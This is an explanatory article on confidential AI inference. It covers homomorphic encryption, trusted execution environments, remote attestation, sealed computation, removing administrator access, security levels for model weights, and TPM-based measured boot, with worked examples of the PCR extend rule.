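# Attestation and sealed storage for confidential AI inference

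## The parties, the attackers and the basic terms

Confidential inference means running an AI model so that the people who own and administer the machines cannot read the users' data or the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A service that achieves this is a **sealed deployment**. Nobody can reach its code and data except through its declared interface, and outsiders can check this before they trust it. Confidential inference is a form of confidential computing, which uses isolation built into processors to protect data while a program works on it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked confidential computing for weights, code and data fourth in importance among AI security tasks.

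Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise its patient notes. The model belongs to an AI company, which rents its machines from a cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security firm and an AI developer, sets out what parties in these positions need. The hospital wants to hide the notes and summaries from both companies. The AI company wants to hide its model's weights and architecture from the hospital and the cloud company, since anyone who copies them has the product. The cloud company has no secrets in the computation, but it does have to keep other customers' data from the hospital and the AI company. It wants to host the service and be able to show that it cannot see the notes, the summaries or the model.

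A service may protect the notes, the weights or both. If the AI company ran a model whose weights anyone can download, it would only need to hide the notes. Whichever the service protects, the first party to guard against is the **operator**, meaning whoever administers the machines the service runs on, including the cloud company, its staff and anyone who has taken over their accounts.

### What ordinary encryption leaves open

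RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* distinguishes data in transit, at rest and in use. Encryption protects the hospital's notes in transit and the weights at rest on a disk. Neither is encrypted in use, because inference consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and ordinary multiplication needs the actual numbers. Software on the server decrypts the weights to load them into memory, then decrypts the notes when they arrive.

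*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the data that is therefore readable in memory: the prompt, the generated text, the weights and the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for the text so far. The host operating system can read all of it, and so can the **hypervisor**, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and allots memory to each. A cloud administrator can use the hypervisor to copy the whole memory of the AI company's virtual machine while the notes are there, and the hospital couldn't detect the copying from its connection.

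### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption is a purely mathematical solution that lets a server compute on data without decrypting them. For example, the server can add an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 to get an encrypted 5 without learning any of the three numbers. The hospital would encrypt its notes, the server would run the model on the ciphertext (the encrypted form), and only the hospital could decrypt the summary.

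Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation because CKKS, the usual scheme for language models, supports only addition, multiplication and shifting values within an encrypted vector. Engineers have to approximate every other function with polynomials. The server can also multiply a ciphertext only a limited number of times before it must refresh it, a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) put the memory needed for Llama3-8B, a small model by current standards, at 112 terabytes before they compressed it about a hundredfold.

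In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismissed the approach in a footnote as too immature for AI inference. That judgment quickly became outdated as systems got faster in 2026. In February, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reported taking just under 100 seconds to generate one token (a word or piece of a word) with Llama-3-8B. In September, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported processing a 128-token prompt in 366 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 processor. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported completing the same task in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and in 21.6 seconds on eight processors of another type. On 30 November the start-up Belfort released a public preview called Bel-0, which generates two tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Bel-0 never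 sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026).

The hospital could still do little with Belfort's preview. Belfort's *Current limitations* limits the prompt to 128 tokens, perhaps a hundred words of a patient's file, and the prompt and answer together to 513. The preview serves one user at a time. Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions*, relaying a report in WIRED, puts the cost at more than 600 times that of an ordinary model and the speed at about one seventieth. Making a key takes an hour, so everyone who tries the demonstration shares one. Belfort stores that key and can read the conversations. By contrast, Asad and Grunseid, who work for the firm Confidential.ai, measured a 1 to 3% loss of throughput for well-configured inference under hardware isolation, on models of up to 229 billion parameters.

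Homomorphic encryption may well keep getting faster, but the harder problem is that these systems hide the hospital's notes while leaving the model's weights exposed to the machine. Jayashankar and colleagues assume a server that holds the weights in plaintext, and Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. An AI company that rents its machines would therefore be handing its model to the cloud company. Homomorphic encryption by itself also does not show that the server ran the right model. A dishonest operator could substitute a cheaper one, and the answer would decrypt just as well. However, the hospital does not have to trust any chip maker, an advantage no hardware scheme can offer. Homomorphic encryption may be the better choice for short inputs to a public model, but hardware isolation remains the usual answer for large proprietary models.

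### The vocabulary of hardware isolation

**Symmetric encryption** uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If the AI company encrypts its weight file this way, anyone who obtains the key can read the file. **Public-key encryption** uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. This lets the hospital send encrypted notes to a service it has never dealt with before. Because public-key operations are slow, the hospital would encrypt the notes with a fresh symmetric key and use the public key only to encrypt that short key. The notes are protected only if the public key belongs to the intended service, and most of the remaining terms concern how to establish that.

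A **hash** is a short fingerprint of a file of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces a 256-bit hash. In hexadecimal, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

The owner of a key pair makes a **signature** with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the AI company signs the hash of its inference program, the hospital can detect a change of even a single byte in the program. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party or device. In a **certificate chain**, each certificate vouches for the key that signs the next one. For example, the chip maker's master key signs a certificate for a product line's key, which signs a certificate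 for an individual processor in the cloud company's data centre. To check the chain, the hospital needs to know only the master public key in advance.

Old signatures remain valid, so an operator could save a truthful signed statement on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and present Monday's statement again. To prevent this replay, the hospital sends a new **nonce**, a random number used once, with each request and rejects any signed statement that does not contain it.

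**Firmware** is software stored in the hardware, such as the code on a motherboard that runs when the power comes on and starts the operating system. The firmware can check the operating system, and something more basic can check the firmware, but this chain has to end at a **root of trust**, a component that everyone assumes behaves correctly and that nothing in the system can check. A typical example is a signing key fixed in a processor at the factory. Anyone who extracts that key can forge statements that pass every test the hospital applies.

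The **trusted computing base** is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the processor, the firmware, the hypervisor, the host operating system and the inference program. A flaw in any of them may expose the notes.

A **trusted execution environment** (TEE) shortens that list. It is a region of computation that the hardware isolates from the machine's operating system and hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a TEE disables debugging tools, which would let an observer follow the program step by step, and can produce signed proof of the code it runs. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine and encrypts its memory against the host. An administrator who copies that memory gets ciphertext instead of the notes.

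A **measurement** is a hash of code or configuration, taken before it runs. Suppose the AI company publishes its inference program and the hospital computes the hash from the published copy. That hash is the reference value, and the machine's measurement should match it. A match identifies the program but is not evidence of its quality, because a program that leaks notes would also match the hash of its published copy.

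**Remote attestation** uses a signed statement to prove to a distant party what hardware and software a machine is running. The hospital sends a nonce. The processor signs and returns an attestation report containing the nonce, the measurement and a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE. The hospital's verifier, the program that checks such evidence, follows the certificate chain to the chip maker, confirms the nonce and compares the measurement with the reference value. The hospital encrypts its notes to that key only after these checks pass. In AI governance, as RAND also notes, "attestation" can more loosely mean assurances about a model's fairness or performance, neither of which hardware attestation establishes.

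**Sealing** means encrypting data so that only a given device in a given measured state can decrypt it. The service might seal past summaries on disk using a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or firmware component that records boot measurements and protects keys. If the operator starts the machine with altered software, the measurements differ and the TPM does not release the key. If the operator moves the disk to another machine, that machine cannot decrypt the summaries either.

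### The attackers

Attackers on the hospital's service differ mainly in how close they can get to the hardware. In rising order of power:

1. An **outside intruder** has no account on the machines. This attacker can send malformed requests, record encrypted traffic and try stolen passwords. An intruder who captures an administrator's account becomes an operator.
2. A **curious administrator** runs the machines as the rules require but reads whatever comes within reach, such as logs, backups and crash dumps. Cryptographers call this kind of party honest-but-curious, and it is the only kind that Fan and colleagues set out to resist.
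3. A **malicious operator with control of the hypervisor** breaks the rules. This operator can pause the virtual machine, tamper with its network traffic, or restart it from an old copy of its disk, which is one form of rollback.
4. A **malicious operator with control of the firmware** also commands code that runs before the hypervisor and beneath it, and may be able to falsify the record of what the machine started. Much depends on which firmware. An operator can often replace the motherboard's, whereas the processor's own security firmware normally needs the manufacturer's signature, so the attacker must find a flaw in it.
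5. An **attacker with physical access** can open the case, attach a probe to the memory modules, or chill the memory chips so that their contents survive removal, the so-called cold boot attack.

It is safer to assume that each attacker also has the powers of those earlier in the list, although this is not always true. A technician with a probe, for example, may not have the hypervisor password. The assumption is plausible for the hospital, because the cloud company employs both the administrators and the technicians.

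Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machines, network and storage. They also list hardware flaws, cold boot attacks and supply-chain tampering, but as risks inherited from the components, some of which a threat model may leave out. They adopt the definition of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose goal is that reading a TEE's contents while the program runs should be "not an economically or logically viable attack". This is weaker than requiring the attack to be impossible, and how much weaker depends on what the contents are worth. For the most dangerous models, those that states might try to steal, a RAND study cited in the paper requires a TEE with protections against physical attack. Clubic gives a real example in TEE.fail, research that exposed weaknesses that a malicious employee or someone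 with physical access to the server could exploit.

This ranking leaves out one possible attacker, whoever writes the software inside the TEE. The AI company doesn't need to control the hypervisor if its own program sends it the notes, and the hardware isolates a malicious program just as it would any other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all three parties to be able to audit the source code and confirm that the running program was built from it.

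None of these defences keeps the service running. Even a cloud company that bars its staff from logging in to customers' machines usually retains a control plane, the administrative interfaces through which it can shut down or reconfigure a machine, and someone can always unplug the hardware. The guarantee therefore does not cover availability. Homomorphic encryption does not change this, and Fan and colleagues also exclude denial of service from their guarantee. A sound design can ensure that a machine switched off halfway through a summary leaves nothing the operator can read. If the hospital cannot do without its summaries, it needs a second supplier.

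## The properties a sealed AI service must have

Abdullah, Freiling and colleagues (2019), in *Sealed Computation*, turned the idea of a sealed service into an exact definition. One party provides a physical container, and a second party seals a program inside it. In the hospital's case, the chip maker provides the container (the processor with its isolation features) and the AI company provides the inference program. The result counts as sealed computation if it meets four requirements:

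- **Sealing:** once the program is inside, neither the chip maker nor the AI company can reach its code or data, apart from changes that the interface allows.
- **Attestation:** while the program runs, the container can produce evidence that it is running the AI company's software. The evidence is unique to that one act of sealing. Changing the program or the container, or sealing the same program into the same container again, produces different evidence.
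- **Black-box:** nobody learns anything about the program's internal state beyond what the interface gives away.
- **Tamper-resistance:** any use that breaks the interface's specification ends the program and destroys the container, so that nobody can recover code or data from it.

Sealing locks out the program's own supplier as well as the maker of the hardware. The AI company can start its program on the rented machine, but it can't then see which notes have arrived. The black-box requirement covers interactions the interface expects, such as a note going in and a summary coming out, while tamper-resistance covers all others, such as a probe on the circuit board.

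### Why the definition needs an auditor

Sealing guarantees nothing about what happened before the program was sealed, so it protects a program that leaks data just as it protects one that doesn't. Outsiders also can't tell from the attestation evidence whether the container isolates anything. The evidence is usually a signature made with a key that the chip maker embedded, and a dishonest chip maker could put such a key in an ordinary computer.

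Abdullah and colleagues therefore add an auditor, an independent party that inspects both the program and the container before the service starts and may not add anything to either. They argue that the users' data and the software are then safe under the condition

AP ∨ (SCP ∧ ASP)

where AP means that the auditing party is honest, SCP that the provider of the sealed hardware is honest, and ASP that the software provider is honest. Five of the eight possible combinations satisfy it. The hospital is safe even if the chip maker and the AI company are both dishonest, provided that the auditor is honest. It loses the guarantee only when a dishonest auditor coincides with at least one dishonest supplier. The cloud company does not appear in the condition at all, so it may misbehave without breaking the guarantee.

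If the AI company or the chip maker is dishonest, the condition implies an honest auditor, who finds the leak and stops the service from starting. If the auditor is dishonest, both suppliers are honest and have built their parts correctly, but the auditor might insert something during the inspection, so each supplier watches the auditor at work. Afterwards, the auditor and the AI company publish a hash of the approved program. The auditor and the chip maker each embed their own key in the container, which gives outsiders evidence that does not depend on the chip maker alone.

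This argument assumes an auditor who never misses anything. Abdullah and colleagues admit that nobody can fully verify a large program and that finished chips are hard to inspect. Their procedure also requires the auditor and the chip maker to attend every restart, which seems impractical in a data centre with thousands of machines. In 2019 they knew of no hardware that could hold the attestation keys of parties who distrust each other. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which covers the extension of Apple's AI service to Google's data centres in 2026, describes a partial solution. For components that could leak user data, Apple bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One dishonest vendor should therefore no longer be able to forge the evidence alone, although neither vendor is an auditor.

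Services can also let the public help audit their software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the published program. One honest and competent inspector may then be enough to expose a leak, whereas an audit divided among several firms requires all of them to be honest. The public can't inspect a processor in this way, so the hospital still has to trust the chip maker.

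An auditor who reads the AI company's program might learn the company's secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoid this by making the program a generic loader that contains no secrets. The weights and architecture arrive separately, encrypted. The hospital can then read all the code that handles its notes without seeing the model.

### A working list for an AI service

The definition covers one program in one container until that program stops. An AI service restarts, keeps weights on disk, answers many users and receives new versions. Fitting the four requirements to such a service gives five properties:

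1. **No administrator access.** Nobody who runs the machines or the service can enter it, watch it work or alter it.
2. **Protected storage.** Weights and saved data stay unreadable outside the approved service, including after a restart, for example because the service seals them to a measured state.
3. **Policy-enforced access.** Mechanisms, and not the judgement of staff, decide who may call the service and which programs receive keys, usually through a key broker.
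4. **Attested code.** Users can check which software is running before they send anything.
5. **No retention beyond the declared interface.** The service keeps and emits only what its published interface provides for. The black-box requirement alone is too weak here, because an interface that includes a debugging log would let the notes out legitimately.

Apple drew up its own list for the service it runs for its phones and computers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency. Apple kept all five when it moved part of the service to Google's machines. The lists match only roughly:

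| Working list | Abdullah and colleagues | Apple | Pattern Labs and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No administrator access | Sealing | No privileged runtime access | Memory isolation, with optional limits on operators |
| Protected storage | Nothing after the program ends | Stateless computation, which leaves no user data to store | Weights encrypted outside the TEE |
| Policy-enforced access | Black-box, in part | Enforceable guarantees, in part | Keys released under an attestation policy |
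| Attested code | Attestation | Verifiable transparency | Attestation, auditable source and checked builds |
| No retention | Black-box | Stateless computation | Containment, optional for user data |
| Not on the working list | Tamper-resistance | Non-targetability | |

Apple's requirement of "enforceable guarantees" means that every other property must rest on a technical mechanism and must not depend on outside equipment, such as a load balancer that might record requests while an engineer is troubleshooting. Apple's requirements protect only users' data, not the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover both. They require that the AI company can confirm that its weights stay inside the system, but treat the same assurance for the hospital's notes as optional. Without that assurance, as they acknowledge, the hospital has to trust the AI company, so a hospital that wants to hide its notes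 from that company needs it.

Apple also includes more in the trusted computing base than is usual with a TEE. On Google's machines, Apple includes everything from the firmware through the host and guest operating systems to the application, and applies its transparency and access rules to all of it. It does this because someone with privileged access to the host might still attack a confidential virtual machine through side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for instance through timing.

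Non-targetability means that an attacker can't target a chosen user's data without attempting to compromise the whole service. Attestation does not provide this. Suppose a technician has extracted the secrets of one of a service's thousand machines. That machine may still pass every check, and an operator who can steer a particular doctor's requests to it will be able to read all of that doctor's notes. Apple hides the sender's identity from the equipment that routes requests, and each device encrypts its request to only a few machines. If each request went to ten of the thousand machines at random, the compromised machine could decrypt 1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose which users they came from. The attacker would need to compromise 991 machines to be certain of reading a particular doctor's next note.

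Spreading requests in this way does not protect the weights. Every machine that runs the model needs them, so a thief may have to compromise only one machine, or one group of machines if the model is too large for one.

### Removing administrators' access

During an outage on an ordinary service, engineers can open a remote shell, a command line on the distant machine, with high privileges. Apple argues that nobody can reliably limit what they do once they are in. An engineer rescuing data from a failing server may copy users' data by accident, and ransomware gangs steal administrators' credentials to get the same access. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), based partly on interviews with 32 experts, RAND raised the same concern about "break glass", or emergency, access. Some people hold this access for legal or compliance reasons, it may include every relevant encryption key, and some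 of the departments involved have little technical knowledge.

Engineers remove this access by leaving the tools out of the software image. Apple's machines have no remote shell or debugging tools and can't enter developer mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the cloud company install no agents, which are control programs that run inside a customer's virtual machine. They also warn that if the weights can be decrypted in a TEE's debug mode, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE as well.

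A sealed service must also restrict its logs, because an engineer tracing a fault may write a whole prompt into one. Apple leaves out general-purpose logging and lets only predefined, audited records and metrics leave the machine. It also prevents additional software from being loaded at runtime, since an administrator could otherwise install the shell that Apple left out.

The AI company can apply much of this to its own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises Amazon's cloud customers to remove all interactive access, make storage read-only, block network access with a firewall inside the machine, and accept only authenticated, authorised and logged commands.

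Having no technical path to customer data protects it better than a rule against access. AWS says that staff have no technical means of reaching customer data in several core services, including its virtual machines and key management service. Its broader controls rely on minimal permissions, temporary credentials, monitoring and approval by several people. Such controls can work for years and still fail if the approvers collude, a thief takes over their accounts or a court orders them to look. If no path exists, the approvers can't grant access even in those cases. Outsiders can also inspect a published software image for a shell, but they can't observe whether staff obey a rule.

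Although the current software version has no path into the service, whoever controls updates can add a shell in the next one. The hospital therefore needs to know who can approve new software, and its own verifier must reject any version that the hospital's policy does not allow.

The control plane also remains a risk, because someone who controls it can expose the weights as well as interrupt the service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the AI company's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and edits the key policy to give themselves permission to decrypt them. This attacker does not need to break into the machine that runs the model.

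### AWS's claim for Nitro

Nitro combines custom cards, a security chip and a minimal hypervisor beneath AWS's virtual machines. AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a virtual machine's memory. Even the most privileged operators can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that Nitro's components never start outbound communication in production. A single hardened service listens on the network and accepts narrowly defined commands. AWS (2026) repeated the claim at a conference and noted that its service terms make the restriction contractual.

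AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the design in late 2022. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven security claims in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the resulting report. Four are that AWS employees can't log in to the host, reach customer content through administrative commands, read encrypted storage or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that administrative commands always require authorisation, that AWS always logs them, and that hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly. Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori presented the result on AWS's behalf as validation of its claims.

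The review is good evidence of the system's design but weak evidence that the machines implement it. Redford and Kuan interviewed AWS's engineers and read its documents, but did no hands-on testing. Their scope excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards, the general control plane and physical security. They say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the implementation matches the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as third-party verification of the implementation, which is a stronger claim than Redford and Kuan make.

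With Nitro, AWS also both designs the isolating hardware and runs the data centre, two roles that Abdullah and colleagues deliberately kept apart. If AWS were dishonest, the guarantee would rest entirely on the auditor, and this auditor did not examine the cards or the hypervisor. A customer who relies on Nitro is therefore trusting AWS, with some outside evidence that AWS designed the system sensibly.

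### Administrators inside the confidential virtual machine

Encrypting memory against the host does not stop an administrator who can enter the virtual machine. Many companies run their services with Kubernetes, a program that deploys and manages software across many machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command, `kubectl exec`, to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine. The administrator then acts as root, the user with full privileges, inside the machine, where the notes are readable.

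EnclaveX moves the trust boundary from the virtual machine to the application. The virtual machine and its GPU first attest to a separate service, which itself runs in a TEE. A module in the virtual machine's kernel then receives a signing key, hashes the inference application and signs the hash. The service checks the hash against the user's policy and, if it matches, sends the decryption keys only to that application. An administrator who opens a session on the virtual machine doesn't receive them. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps in the kernel, because a root user could otherwise copy the keys from the application's memory.

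In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200, the extra protection caused no measurable slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The application check added about 15 milliseconds to an attestation that took 1.16 seconds. Confidential mode itself had a throughput overhead of about 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64, far above the 1 to 3% that Asad and Grunseid measured for well-configured inference. Schambach and colleagues attribute this overhead to encrypting and copying data between the processor and the GPU, which matters less when the GPU does more computation per transfer.

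These tests provide more evidence about speed than about security. Schambach and colleagues report no attempt to break in as an administrator. For performance, their software relies on the virtual machine's memory encryption and adds none of its own, so only the kernel's restrictions keep a root user away from the keys. They used a pre-production test machine, skipped the step that verifies the processor's signed report, and installed the module's signing key by hand. EnclaveX is a plausible option for companies that must leave Kubernetes administrators with full powers, but a company that controls its own software image could more simply configure that image to refuse interactive sessions.

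### NVIDIA's lists of what is and is not covered

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its reference design for confidential virtual machines, lists what the design should prevent. A host administrator should not be able to read the virtual machine's memory, and an attacker should not find unencrypted weights on disk. Nobody should be able to extract keys from the usual places where virtual machines store secrets, or attach standard debugging and administrative tools to the workload. NVIDIA says that the design does not protect against:

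- a malicious software image from the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine
- an application that logs users' data
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels
- physical attack
- denial of service

The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives nearly the same lists for cluster and node administrators. It says the design blocks standard administrative tools, whereas Schambach and colleagues found that the usual setup leaves kubectl exec available. The difference probably comes from how the guest software is configured, so the hospital's verifier should check that configuration too.

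A malicious image, vulnerable code and careless logging are all faults in the AI company's software, which an auditor would examine. NVIDIA argues that the parties usually don't need unrestricted review of each other's source code. It says they can instead agree on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and a key-release policy, and keep source review for high-assurance cases. But the hospital has good reason to prefer the full audit that Pattern Labs and Anthropic want, because attestation alone does not reveal careless logging.

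### Stricter demands for model weights

RAND defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. Level 5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

For level 4, RAND asks for confidential computing when it is available. It must resist physical attack, which NVIDIA's reference design does not do by itself. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND also requires that the TEE generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, and that its code be specified in advance, audited and signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that, for such dangerous models, the AI company may want to lock even itself out of the weights from the start of training.

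RAND's level 4 also requires four independent layers of security and a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The limit works because frontier models are large. At 100 kilobytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 116 days to copy. A patient's note is only a few kilobytes and would leave in a fraction of a second, so the same limit would not protect the hospital's patient data.

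Level 5 raises the number of independent layers to eight. It also requires formal verification of key hardware, constant inference time, so that delays leak no information, and keys with no other means of recovery. The weights must stay on a completely isolated network except in production use. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

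Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) are developing a detailed standard for level 5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, aiming to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They find that current AI chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, while the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. Current chips also lack a way to stop an attacker from combining several authorised operations into a sequence that leaks the weights.

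Under the draft, the most sensitive models stay on a network with no external connections, where they are developed, trained and used internally. A hospital therefore could not send its notes to one of these models.

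## Measured boot and the trusted platform module

The hospital's verifier has to find out which software started on the AI company's rented machine. It can't rely on the machine's answer, because altered software could return the expected hash. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. They wrote for routers and firewalls, but servers use the same chips and much the same procedure. In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it and sends the hash to a trusted platform module (TPM), which should prevent later programs from erasing it.

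### From power-on to the inference server

A typical server boots in four steps:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small piece of code that nothing has checked. Ideally this code is immutable, meaning that nobody can rewrite it after manufacture. It hashes the rest of the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware prepares the hardware. It hashes the drivers of add-in cards, the security settings and the boot loader, a small program that finds and starts the operating system. Then it starts the boot loader.
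3. The boot loader hashes the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the start-up options it will pass to the kernel. Then it starts the kernel.
4. The kernel hashes the inference server and starts it. Linux can do this with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes programs and kernel extensions as the system loads them.

The TPM accumulates these hashes in at most 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs). In the usual layout, PCR 0 covers the first firmware, PCR 4 the boot loader, PCR 7 the rules for which boot loaders may run, and PCR 10 the programs that IMA measures. Separate registers let the AI company, for instance, update its kernel without changing the expected value for the firmware. A single register may still accumulate thousands of measurements.

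### The extend rule

Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register with a new measurement. The rule, as it appears in TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to open-source firmware, is

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two values end to end. These boot registers start at zero when the machine resets.

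A two-digit hash makes the rule easy to check by hand, though it is far too short to be secure. This toy hash joins two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing the result by 97. Suppose the firmware's measurement is 37, the boot loader's is 52 and the kernel's is 81.

| Component | Measurement | Register before | Joined number | Register after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 37 | 00 | 0037 | 37 |
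| Boot loader | 52 | 37 | 3752 | 66 |
| Kernel | 81 | 66 | 6681 | 85 |

The hospital therefore expects 85. If the measurements of the boot loader and kernel arrived in the opposite order, the register would go from 37 to 95 and end at 46. This sensitivity to order is useful because the same programs can be safe in one order and unsafe in another. For example, a program that checks the disk for tampering is of little use if it starts after the inference server has loaded from that disk.

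Suppose an operator has altered the boot loader, so that its measurement is 53. The firmware extends the register to 67 before the altered boot loader runs. A correct measurement of the kernel then gives 88 instead of 85. The altered boot loader can't write 85 into the register directly, so it would have to extend the register with a false measurement that produces 85. With the toy hash, sending 78 in place of the kernel's measurement would work. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value, and trying values at random would take around 2^256 attempts.

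### The event log and the quote

The hospital can't tell from the number 85 which programs produced it, so the machine keeps an event log outside the TPM that lists each measurement with a description. The log is unsigned and the operator can edit it, but the verifier can detect edits by applying the extend rule to the logged measurements. If the operator changed 53 to 52 in the log, the calculation would give 85 while the TPM still reported 88. The *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets the TPM standard, explains that the registers validate the log, not the reverse.

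The early boot stages always run in the same order, so the verifier can compare one register with one reference value and consult the log only if they differ. An operating system loads programs in a varying order, so its registers may never have a single correct value. The verifier then has to check the log entry by entry.

The hospital also needs evidence that the register values came from a real TPM. The manufacturer gives each TPM an **endorsement key**, a key pair that identifies it, and normally issues a certificate for the public half. The TPM signs statements about its registers with a different key, the **attestation key**. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), using separate attestation keys preserves privacy and limits exposure of the endorsement key.

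The verifier must still confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (Narayanan, Almási and colleagues, 2023) describes how the open-source program Keylime does this. Keylime's registration server sends the machine a specially constructed secret, which the machine can return only if the TPM and its attestation key are authentic.

To request a **quote**, the hospital sends a nonce and a list of registers. The TPM reads those registers and signs their values together with the nonce, using the attestation key. The quote doesn't include the event log, which the machine sends separately. Fedorkow and colleagues advise the verifier to distrust the machine if any of the following is true:

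- the signature is wrong
- the nonce differs from the one sent
- the log does not reproduce the signed registers
- important log entries do not match their reference values
- the answer took too long to arrive

A compromised machine could try to pass attestation by forwarding the nonce to an honest machine and returning that machine's quote. To prevent this, Fedorkow and colleagues require the certificate for the attestation key to carry the same serial number as the certificate for the key that secures the connection. Matching serial numbers show that the quote came from the machine the verifier is connected to.

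None of this protects the notes unless the hospital acts on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs results where nobody checks them.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot checks the signature of each program against keys stored on the machine and usually halts if the check fails. Measured boot lets any program start but records it. If an operator installs an altered kernel, secure boot stops the machine. With measured boot alone, the machine starts, but the hospital's verifier finds the wrong value in the record and withholds the notes.

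Secure boot alone gives the hospital little evidence. The check happens on the machine, where an administrator may be able to change the accepted keys. An old software version with a known flaw also still has a valid signature. Many systems therefore use both secure boot and measured boot, and record the secure boot rules in PCR 7.

AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, which covers the TPM in Amazon's virtual machines, lets customers choose between the two kinds of evidence. A policy based on PCR 4 accepts one exact boot program and needs a new value after every update. A policy based on PCR 7 accepts anything signed with the customer's certificate, so it keeps working after updates but also accepts old images. To exclude them, the customer has to issue a new certificate and change the policy. For the hospital, PCR 4 is the stronger evidence because it identifies a particular program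 and not just its signer.

### What measured boot assumes

A valid quote is good evidence about the running software only if five assumptions hold:

1. The first code is honest. If it isn't, it can send the TPM the expected hashes and start something else, and no later measurement is reliable.
2. Every stage measures the next one completely. If a stage leaves out a program or setting, an operator can change that part without changing any register.
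3. The registers reset only when the whole machine does. Otherwise an attacker can clear the record of altered software and replace it with the record of a normal boot.
4. The link between the TPM and the processor is sound. An attacker on the link might change measurements on their way to the TPM or read secrets on their way back.
5. What the machine measured at boot is still what runs. If an attacker takes over the kernel later through a flaw in its code, the registers keep their old, reassuring values.

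Fedorkow and colleagues point out that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee the first code that runs. The machine's manufacturer has to protect it, for instance by making it immutable or accepting only signed updates. On AWS, customers can't check this code through the TPM, because AWS controls the code and keeps PCR 0 and PCR 1 constant so that it can update the code safely. A hospital whose AI company rents from AWS therefore has to trust AWS for the first stage of the boot.

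The link between the TPM and the processor matters most when the TPM is a separate chip. Researchers have captured disk encryption keys from the wires between the two with equipment costing about $10. Encrypting the traffic prevents this eavesdropping. A thief could also move a genuine TPM into a counterfeit machine, and the counterfeit's attestation might then be indistinguishable from a real machine's. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore advise owners to protect the hardware physically.

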